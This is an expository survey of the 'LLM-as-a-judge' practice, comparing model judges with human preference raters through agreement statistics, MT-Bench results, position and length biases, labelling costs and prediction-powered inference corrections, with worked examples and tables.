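# Language models as substitutes for human preference data, and where the substitution fails

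## What human preference data are and how a model judge imitates them

Human preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers people judged better, or of the scores people gave them. Developers use these records to rank and train language models. Collecting human judgments is slow and expensive, so many developers now have a language model, called a model judge, compare or score the answers instead. This practice is known as "LLM-as-a-judge". The model judge's verdict is a cheaper proxy for human judgment. Common ways of comparing its verdicts with people's can give very different estimates of how good the same judge is.

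### How people make a label

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a preference comparison. A user asks a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant, answers that the money supply will increase, then repeats this with small additions. Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, gives a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. A rater reads both answers and picks one or declares a tie. The label consists of the prompt, the two answers and that choice.

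The label doesn't record why the person preferred one answer or how strongly, so someone who slightly prefers Vicuna's answer to LLaMA's gives the same label as someone who finds LLaMA's useless.

Most public labels come from Arena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena. Visitors type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, vote, and learn the names afterwards. They can also vote for a tie or mark both answers as bad. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

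Researchers usually turn votes into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Each AI model *i* gets a strength θᵢ, and the probability that people prefer its answer to model *j*'s is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Equal strengths give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Fitting finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. This takes a fair number of votes, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 before a model goes on the leaderboard.

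Developers also train reward models on the labels. A reward model scores answers, and the scores guide the further training of another model. In October 2026 Arena described a method of this kind for training image generators, which used five million votes.

Researchers ask people for their opinions because older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, work poorly when good answers can differ widely. These metrics count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. That is tolerable for translation, where good versions of a sentence tend to resemble each other. But one of the test prompts that Zheng and colleagues wrote asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii. Two excellent posts might share little beyond the place names, and a dull post that reused the reference's phrases would score higher than both.

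### The same task, given to a model

A model judge gets the rater's materials as text. The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and lists what to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also warns against favouring an answer for its position, length or assistant name. The user's question and the two answers, marked A and B, follow these instructions. The model returns a short explanation and then a code for A, B or a tie, which a script extracts.

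GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to the bond question, describing it as relevant and accurate and LLaMA's as repetitive. Most people would surely choose the same way. Yet Vicuna's paragraph on interest rates has the economics backwards, since bond purchases by a central bank tend to push rates down. A hurried human rater could miss this error too, and the label would look the same whether or not they noticed it.

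Newer prompts can be much simpler. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, asked judges only which response better served the user's request, with at most three sentences of justification and a final line for the verdict. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because judges have a position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If the judge picked the same model's answer both times, that model won. Otherwise they recorded a tie. Their five judges gave the same result in both orders in 79% to 89% of comparisons.

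In the pairwise format, the judge chooses between two answers. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. Single-answer grading needs far fewer judgments when there are many models to compare. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, count *mn* judgments for *n* models and *m* prompts, against *mn*(*n* − 1) for all pairs in both orders. With 18 models and 500 prompts, that is 9,000 judgments against 153,000. A common way to reduce the number of pairwise judgments is to compare every model with one fixed opponent. Single scores can miss small differences between two answers, and they may shift when a different model is the judge.

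The remaining format, reference-guided grading, adds a model solution to the prompt. Unlike ROUGE, which counts shared words, the judge uses the solution's content. This format suits questions with a right answer. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths problem in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt. When the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out separately beforehand, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

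Findings on which format best reproduces human rankings partly conflict. Gao and colleagues found pairwise comparison much better for weak judges and single scores slightly better for strong ones. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) found that written scores beat comparisons for every judge they tried except GPT-4o. The answer scale may explain part of the difference. The comparisons in *JuStRank* let the judge mark a preference as slight or strong, and Gao and colleagues found that such five-point comparisons usually do worse than a plain choice of winner.

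### Measuring likeness to people

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It needs to be compared with two baselines, chance and human-human agreement. A rater choosing at random between two options will match another rater 50% of the time, or 33% of the time if ties are a third option. Human-human agreement is how often people agree with each other on the same items.

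The way ties are counted can change the agreement rate a great deal. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and model judges compared research ideas from AI systems. Two people gave the same verdict on only 44% of comparisons, but they picked opposite winners on just 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict as people on 64% and also picked the opposite winner on 10%. Much of the disagreement came from one rater calling a tie where the other had a preference. An agreement rate that leaves out ties therefore can't be compared directly with one that counts them.

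Raters also have habits, and habits produce agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater picked each answer as often as before but without regard to the item. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of items and each picks answer A 70% of the time. By chance, both would pick A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of items and both would pick B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so Pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the raters' agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

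If the raters still agree on 80% of items but each picks A half the time, kappa rises to 0.60. If each picks A 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. In the second case, out of 100 items, both raters chose A on 80 and each chose B alone on 10, so they never agreed that B was better.

Real judges show the same effect. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with a majority of human experts at similar rates, 75.3% and 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation and −0.01 on another that hardly ever occurred. With so few positive cases, a handful of disagreements determines kappa, and a low value may reflect the sample more than the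 judge. It makes sense to report the raw agreement rate alongside kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters, works with missing ratings, and can weight small disagreements on a scale less heavily than large ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses it for a group of judges and also reports pairwise kappas and raw agreement.

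*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to both statistics because they measure consistency between raters, whereas anyone choosing a judge wants accuracy against the truth. This seems right for safety labels with a verified answer. The objection is weaker for preference votes, where the judge has to reproduce people's choices.

If a judge scores every answer exactly two points lower than people do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs but never match them. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges in two steps. Thirty-six had a correlation of 0.80 or better with human scores, and only 27 of those passed the second step, which used kappa to compare their agreement with people to the agreement between people.

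### Single verdicts and whole rankings

All these measures work item by item. Someone who wants to know which of two models is better cares about the total, and a judge can get the total right while getting many items wrong. Suppose people compare models X and Y on 20 prompts and prefer X on 11 of them. Two imaginary judges then vote on the same prompts:

| Rater | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Agreement with people | Kappa |
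|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 9 | – | – |
| Judge P | 9 | 11 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Judge Q | 11 | 9 | 60% | 0.19 |

Judge P differs from people on only two prompts, but it picks Y over X both times, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Judge Q differs on eight prompts, four in each direction, so its errors cancel and X still ranks first, as it does with people. Gera and colleagues argue that for real judges, too, the number of errors matters less to a ranking than whether the errors favor particular models.

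Han and Kim measured agreement on both individual votes and model rankings, using 4,000 Arena votes covering nine models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 with the individual votes, but its ranking put 34 of the 36 model pairs in the same order as the human ranking. That gives a Kendall's tau of 0.89, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order. The kappas somewhat understate agreement, because Han and Kim kept only votes with a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. Each vote also came from a single user, whose taste might be unusual.

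A judge that has low agreement with humans on individual items can also rank poorly. Han and Kim predicted that the median tau of their judges would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, put only 21 of the 36 pairs in the human order, barely better than chance. Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, which may or may not be the cause.

It also matters which comparisons a judge gets wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, votes between two nearly equal competitors are close to coin flips, so a reversed verdict there carries little information, while one between a strong and a weak competitor distorts the ranking much more. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all picked the human winner exactly 60% of the time and differed only in where their errors fell. The rankings got sharply worse as the errors moved to the unevenly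 matched pairs. In an experiment with school texts that teachers had ranked for readability, the small model Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both answer orders on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their final rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers', at 0.68 and 0.69.

So the right measure depends on the use. Picking a chatbot from a leaderboard requires a sound ranking. Preference training uses individual verdicts, so the item-level figure matters more there, even if some random errors cancel out over many examples.

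Models are harder to rank when they are close in quality, which is often when people most want a ranking. Gao and colleagues found that with GPT-4o as the judge, the rank correlation on one set of prompts fell by 25 points when they counted only models within about 40 rating points of each other on Arena. In July 2026, Arena introduced its own substitute for votes, a reward model trained on millions of them. Arena reports that it predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5. Its scores for newly released models had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the later human results, and it identified the better of two models more than 90% of the time when the true gap was over 10 points. Neither the reward model nor Arena's human votes can separate models within 5 points of each other.

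## The view that a strong model can replace human raters

Those who think a strong model can replace human raters start from the fact that people often disagree about which of two answers is better. If two careful readers disagree on a fifth of all comparisons, no model can always agree with both, so it makes no sense to demand perfect agreement with any one person. Holders of this view argue that the fair standard is for a model to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. They add that strong models meet this standard, that their labels cost far less than people's, and that each label comes with a written reason.

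Zheng and colleagues made this argument in 2023, calling the model judge a "scalable and explainable way to approximate human preferences". They still treated human evaluation as the gold standard and kept collecting votes on Chatbot Arena.

Many researchers now check that a model agrees with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other, then let the model do the rest of the rating. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two human experts scored the same conversations for skills such as conflict resolution, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.45 to 0.64. A model agreed with the experts about as well, and the later analysis uses only the model's scores. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared GPT-5-nano with three annotators on 60 items in each of two domains.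 The model agreed with people on 62–80% of items, and people agreed with each other on 69–77%, rates the researchers called comparable. OpenAI was more cautious with *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, and used the experts' verdicts for its main results. Its automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 71%.

These checks are often small. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. But the test had only ten pairs of research reports, with five expert votes on each. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement rate is 54% to 80%, so the judge may agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, or slightly less often.

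The human agreement rate used for comparison should also come from the same task. *MindTailor* (2026), which concerns emotional support, uses the human-human agreement that Zheng and colleagues measured on general chatbot questions three years earlier. People might well disagree more about what comforts someone than about whether someone solved an equation. Results across many tasks are mixed. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), a model could replace one annotator without an unacceptable loss of agreement in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset.

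### What a label costs

The claim that AI labels cost less than human ones has the firmest support. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper on training models with AI labels instead of human ones, estimates $0.67 for a human preference label and $0.06 for one from GPT-4, including a second call with the answers in reverse order. Models have become cheaper since. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives $1 or more for a human label, sometimes over $10, and less than a cent for an AI label. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports $0.001 to $0.015 per comparison for AI judges that read each pair twice. Zheng and colleagues paid their human raters $20 for 20 questions with two votes on each, or about 50 cents a vote.

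Short, simple items cost less to label, whether a person or a model does it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at a cost of $416, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Expert judgment costs much more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) values the time that 51 lawyers spent on 3,069 scores and comparisons at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment. The experts in *GDPval* needed over an hour for each comparison.

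Models are also faster, mostly because they can work in parallel and without breaks. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that people needed one to two hours per 100 examples, or 36 to 72 seconds each, to decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. A model takes seconds to minutes per item, so it may be no quicker than a person on a single item, but a developer can send it thousands of items at once and have the results the same day. Models can also save a lot of time per item on longer tasks. According to *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), Croxford and colleagues (2025) cut evaluation time by 96% by using a model instead of human experts on clinical material.

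The price of a label leaves out some of its cost, whether a person or a model produces it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* warns against treating what a provider charges for a model as the true cost of running it. It also reports that crowdworkers nominally cost $41 per 100 examples, but $93 per 100 usable ones, because the researchers also had to pay workers whose answers they discarded. The estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* leaves out the cost of training the annotators and setting up the model. Corrections like these might double or halve a figure, but they can't close the gap between human and model costs, which was about tenfold in 2023 and is a hundredfold or more now.

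### The MT-Bench study

The claim that models meet the human standard historically rests on the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and roleplay. Every question has two turns. In one, the first turn is a request for a blog post about Hawaii, and the second is an instruction to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B.

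Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then compared answers from two unnamed models at a time. Each judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. For some questions, such as those in maths, they could look at a reference solution. The model judges compared all the pairs. To see whether the results held for ordinary users, the researchers also randomly sampled 3,000 single-turn votes from the 30,000 that Chatbot Arena had gathered in its first month.

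They calculated the agreement rate twice, once counting ties as a third verdict and once using only the comparisons where both raters chose a winner. If a judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, they recorded a tie.

| Raters | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn: GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| MT-Bench, first turn: two people | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
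| MT-Bench, second turn: GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 |
| MT-Bench, second turn: two people | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 |
| Arena: GPT-4 and a visitor | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 |
| Arena: GPT-3.5 and a visitor | 54% of 3,061 | 83% of 1,567 |
| Arena: Claude-v1 and a visitor | 53% of 3,062 | 84% of 1,475 |

The study became known for finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other. That figure comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with people was three points higher than people's agreement with each other on the first turn and one point lower on the second, so the rates were still close. The Arena has no figure for agreement between people because only one visitor judged each comparison.

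Leaving out ties cuts the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and people by more than a third, from 1,343 to 859. The remaining comparisons are the easier ones, where both saw a clear winner. They also exclude every case in which the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict, which removes many of the worst verdicts of a judge with a strong position bias. This is how GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which kept only about half of their comparisons, could reach 83% and 84% agreement on the Arena, close to GPT-4's 87%, even though they were 10 or 11 points behind it with ties included.

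The same figures show how often a judge and a person picked opposite winners. GPT-4 and a person did so in 15% of 859 first-turn comparisons, which is about 10% of the original 1,343. The corresponding figure for two people was about 13%. On the Arena, all three judges contradicted visitors in roughly 8% or 9% of all comparisons. The weaker judges therefore reversed people's choices no more often than GPT-4 did, but they failed to reach a stable verdict more often. These failures matter more for individual labels than for rankings.

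Agreement also depends on which models are compared. Excluding ties, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the six models on MT-Bench were very unequal. GPT-4 won 56% of its coding comparisons, while LLaMA-13B won 2%. Easy pairs also help people agree with each other, so they don't explain why GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as a second person did. But 85% agreement is too much to expect when a judge compares two similar models.

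### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

It may seem odd that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues took it as a sign that GPT-4's verdicts match the majority view. A judge can do this without being any wiser than the people it replaces. Suppose each person sides with the majority on 90% of questions and departs from it on the other 10%, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree when both side with the majority or both depart from it:

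0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose two human raters are choosing between two responses, and each independently picks the majority view 90% of the time. They agree with each other 82% of the time. A judge that always names the majority view agrees with each of them 90% of the time, because it never departs from that view. If most people are fooled by a confident wrong answer, the judge chooses it too, and its agreement rate stays at 90%.

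Zheng and colleagues made a similar point in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. They therefore warned that the rate of agreement between people can understate how well people do, and added the majority vote as another rater. On the first turn, with ties excluded, individual people matched the majority 90% of the time and each other 81% of the time.

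GPT-4 matched the majority 85% of the time, as often as it matched individuals. This is some evidence against the idea that it was tracking the majority, because a judge that did so with only occasional errors should match the majority more often than it matches any one person. With ties included, GPT-4 matched the majority on 67% of comparisons, while individual people did so on 81%. The figures for people are somewhat inflated, since with so few raters per question each person's own vote helps decide the majority. Even so, a better judge could have matched the majority more often than GPT-4 did.

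*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) later reanalysed the same votes and found that GPT-4 agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha on the 761 comparisons that had at least two human ratings, counting a tie as a smaller disagreement than an opposite winner. Alpha was 0.478 between people and 0.396 between people and GPT-4. The best of three newer open-weight judges, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.426. The gap between GPT-4 and people isn't large, and 0.478 is itself low, but it means that whether GPT-4 did better or worse than another person depends on how agreement is calculated. In three runs with the same prompt, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of comparisons.

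A more basic problem with judging a model by the standard of another person is that this treats the model as one more rater on a panel, whereas developers who accept the argument usually have the model give all the labels. Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI data as low in noise but high in bias. If hundreds of people label 10,000 pairs, one rater's preference for long answers or jokes has little effect on the total, but a single model with the same preference can bias all 10,000 labels. An item-by-item agreement rate gives random and systematic errors the same weight.

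Defenders of model judges reasonably reply that a consistent bias is easier to measure and correct than the scattered errors of many people. The strength of this argument depends on which biases a judge has and whether the corrections work.

### Position, length and wrong sums

Zheng and colleagues looked for several such biases. To test the effect of position, they had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, then asked each judge to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. This was partly because it preferred the name "Assistant A", and its consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants.

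One of their examples is about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 saw an answer from GPT-3.5 followed by one from Vicuna-13B, and judged GPT-3.5's better because it was more detailed and covered more topics. With the order reversed, it judged Vicuna's better and gave almost the same reasons.

Nearly identical answers are a harsh test, since a person might also struggle to choose between them. The bias shrank when the answers differed in quality, and GPT-4 was consistent on 99% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject, at 86% on maths and coding but only 36% on humanities questions.

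The main remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, as Han and Kim did, which doubles the cost. A cheaper alternative is to put the answers in random order and ask once. Over many comparisons, each model benefits from the favoured position about equally often, so the ranking is roughly right, although individual labels may still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three worked examples of good judgments to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but each call cost four times as much and its agreement with people hardly changed.

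The researchers tested for verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer answers that are no better, using 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding any information, then put the rephrased list before the original. An answer explaining how DNA becomes RNA and then protein, for example, now listed transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7%).

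GPT-4 also made errors when grading maths. In one comparison, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. One assistant gave the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 listed the three amounts correctly but added them up to $295 and judged the second assistant correct. When asked the same question without seeing the assistants' answers, it gave the correct total of $280. Telling the judge to solve the problem before grading reduced its failures from 14 of 20 to 6, but it sometimes copied an assistant's mistake into its own working. Using the reference solution described earlier reduced failures to 3.

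The study also examined whether model judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, but there was too little data to tell whether this was bias.

### Newer judges on the same questions

Researchers have since tested newer judges than GPT-4 and Claude-v1 against the human votes on MT-Bench. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest such test, which covered 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 2,391 comparisons. Excluding comparisons that people called ties, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 85%, the same figure GPT-4 had on its own tie-free comparisons in 2023. The earlier result has therefore held up, and even small, cheap models now come close to it.

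The number has therefore hardly changed despite three years of progress, probably because the human votes set a limit. When two people agree only about 81% of the time, even a perfect judge of the majority view can't get far above 90%. On JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, the same 21 judges differed much more, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. MT-Bench can still show that a judge is roughly as good as another rater on its questions, but it can no longer show which of two good judges is better.

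Norman and colleagues stress that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were only 0.38 to 0.51 and conclude that raw agreement badly overstates how well judges discriminate. Part of the gap between agreement and kappa seems to come from ties, which the agreement figure excludes and kappa apparently includes. With two verdicts used equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. People reached an alpha of only 0.478 on a subset of these comparisons, so a kappa near 0.5 doesn't show that a judge is worse than a person, though the two statistics aren't strictly comparable.

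Soumik kept ties in the data and tested five judges on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. With a minimal prompt, agreement with human raters ranged from 58% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik then had the judges reason step by step and score each answer on five criteria, with the answers shown in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 69.5%, and the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.5% to 71%, the best result. In the original study, two people agreed 63% of the time on the first turn and 67% on the second. The same model could therefore agree with a human rater less often or more often than another person would, depending on the prompt, so it is risky to say that a model has met the standard without specifying the prompt.

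The evidence on position bias has become harder to interpret. Soumik reported negligible bias in all five judges, but the test used two identical answers. Judges in 2023 could already pass that test. Zheng and colleagues noted that they always declared a tie between identical answers, even though they often gave inconsistent verdicts on similar ones. Norman and colleagues used real MT-Bench answers and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was under one percentage point for Claude Opus 4.6, 8 points for GPT-5.4 and 19 points for the small model Qwen 3 8B. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had negligible bias in Soumik's test, it was 12.5 points.

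Position bias can also change with the material, so checking for it on one benchmark isn't enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off on MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on their order in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had just 142 such cases on the same material.

Results on length conflict as well. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of an answer and any judge's verdict. Soumik compared short answers with versions roughly three times as long that added no new facts. The long version's share of verdicts exceeded the short version's by 44 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both had shown almost no length bias in the other study. Claude Sonnet 4 favored the short version by 12 points. Soumik's test seems the better measure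 of bias because it changes the length while keeping the content nearly the same, although a single model wrote all the padding. Formatting had an even larger effect on most of the judges, and surface features like these affect what an agreement rate measures.

Swapping the order of the answers still helps some judges, but it can also lower their scores. On MT-Bench, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by almost 5 points and made less difference to the other four judges. On LLMBar, where each comparison pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 73% to 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 84% to 76%. When a judge's verdict changed with the order, it was counted as a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar, so the judge lost credit for any correct verdict it had given. Some of those correct verdicts were presumably lucky guesses.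 For comparisons like these, Soumik recommends step-by-step reasoning instead, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 74% to 87%.

This work on MT-Bench doesn't extend the result to safety. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested helpfulness and largely neglected safety, and that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. They expected that changing the prompt would be enough to cover honesty and harmlessness, but they didn't test this. Their standard prompt includes depth and level of detail as criteria and doesn't mention harm. By those criteria, a thorough answer to a request for help with a crime would rank above a refusal.

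## The view that a model judge needs a human sample beside it

Defenders of model judges say that a consistent bias is easier to correct than the scattered errors of many people. Holders of the middle view accept this, but add that developers can't correct a bias without knowing its size, and need human labels on the same kind of material to measure it. Judging more items doesn't help, because if a judge favours one model by six points, another ten thousand verdicts only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. On this view, developers should use a judge to get more out of a limited number of human labels, not to replace them.

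*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) proposed evaluating AI models this way, using a small human sample to measure the judge's bias and the judge's verdicts to cover the rest. How much this reduces the need for human labels depends on how closely the judge matches people on individual items, and the reduction is smaller than the agreement rates in the last section might suggest.

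### Adding a correction to the judge's average

The usual method is prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many cheap machine predictions, of protein structures for example, and few real measurements. For simple averages it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey statistics. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the estimate of the human win rate is:

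estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (human − judge) on the labelled set

Suppose a judge compares model X with a rival on 10,000 prompts and prefers X on 62% of them. The judge and people then both compare the two models on another 400 prompts, sampled at random from the same source. On these, the judge prefers X 61% of the time and people prefer X 55% of the time. The corrected estimate of how often people prefer X is 62% + (55% − 61%) = 56%.

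The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the second term subtracts, on average, the bias in the first. This holds only if the labelled prompts come from the same distribution as the rest and the judge is independent of the labels. A developer who rewrote the judge's prompt until it matched these 400 labels would need new labels for the correction.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With N items in the large set and n in the labelled set, the variance is:

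variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

The first term is 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000, or about 0.00002. For the second, suppose the judge and people differ on 20% of items. The difference is then +1 or −1 on those items and 0 on the others, so its mean square is 0.20. Subtracting the square of its mean, 0.06², leaves a variance of 0.196, and dividing by 400 gives 0.00049. The total is about 0.00051. The 400 human labels alone would give a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 / 400, or 0.00062, which is 1.2 times as large. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as one from about 480 human labels.

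A weight on the judge's contribution improves on this. The formula becomes:

estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on the large set − judge's mean on the labelled set)

In this form, the human labels supply the estimate, and the judge supplies an adjustment in case the labelled prompts happened to be unusually favourable or unfavourable to model X. With λ = 1 this is the plain estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and that with a well-chosen weight its variance is never higher than that of the human labels alone. The best weight is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's verdicts. In the example it is 0.58, which makes the estimate from 400 human labels as precise as one from about 600 human labels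 alone.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | 61.0–63.0% | – |
| People alone | 55% | 50.1–59.9% | 400 |
| Judge with plain correction | 56% | 51.6–60.4% | about 480 |
| Judge with tuned weight | 55.6% | 51.6–59.5% | about 600 |

Using the judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval accounts only for the random choice of prompts, not for the judge's bias. From the other three rows, the developer can't conclude that people prefer X by more than a couple of points.

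### Why 80% agreement saves so little

A judge that agrees with people four times out of five and reads 10,000 items adds the equivalent of only 80 to 200 human labels, because a yes-or-no label isn't very noisy to begin with. Its variance is at most 0.25, when the win rate is 50%. The variance of the difference between the human and judge labels is close to the rate at which they disagree, here 0.20. Correcting for the judge's bias therefore takes almost as many human labels as measuring the win rate directly.

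The table below uses the same reasoning to show the effect of higher agreement. It assumes a win rate of 50%, errors equally common in both directions, and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Judge's agreement with people | 400 labels, plain correction | 400 labels, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 333 | 476 |
| 80% | 500 | 625 |
| 85% | 667 | 784 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,111 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 2,105 |

In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people on 70% of comparisons between closely matched models. At that rate, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge. Large savings begin only above 90% agreement, which a judge may be unable to reach when the labels are single human votes. On MT-Bench, the ceiling of about 90% limits the saving to a factor of less than three, under the table's assumptions.

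Savings in practice have also been modest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports that an equivalent method from 2018, which used older metrics such as ROUGE instead of a judge, improved efficiency by about 10%. In the later language-model studies it reviews, the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%. The formula seems to predict the gain well. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) tested a closely related method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the saving in labels matched the saving predicted from the variances.

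Outside chatbot evaluation, *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used model labels in regressions on four collections of short texts. On average, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning both came closer to the results from full expert labelling than a small expert sample alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its results varied more between datasets.

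The value of a gain this size depends on the price of a human label. In the worked example, running the judge on 10,400 comparisons would cost between $10 and $156 at the prices Soumik reports, and would save about 200 human labels. At 50 cents a vote, those labels cost $100, so an expensive judge could cost more than it saves. If the labels come from lawyers at $16 each, they cost $3,200, far more than even the most expensive judge.

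### Correcting by error rates

Another way to correct a judge uses its two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge passes good answers at the rate θ × sensitivity and wrongly passes bad ones at the rate (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). Adding these gives the observed pass rate, and solving for θ gives:

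θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

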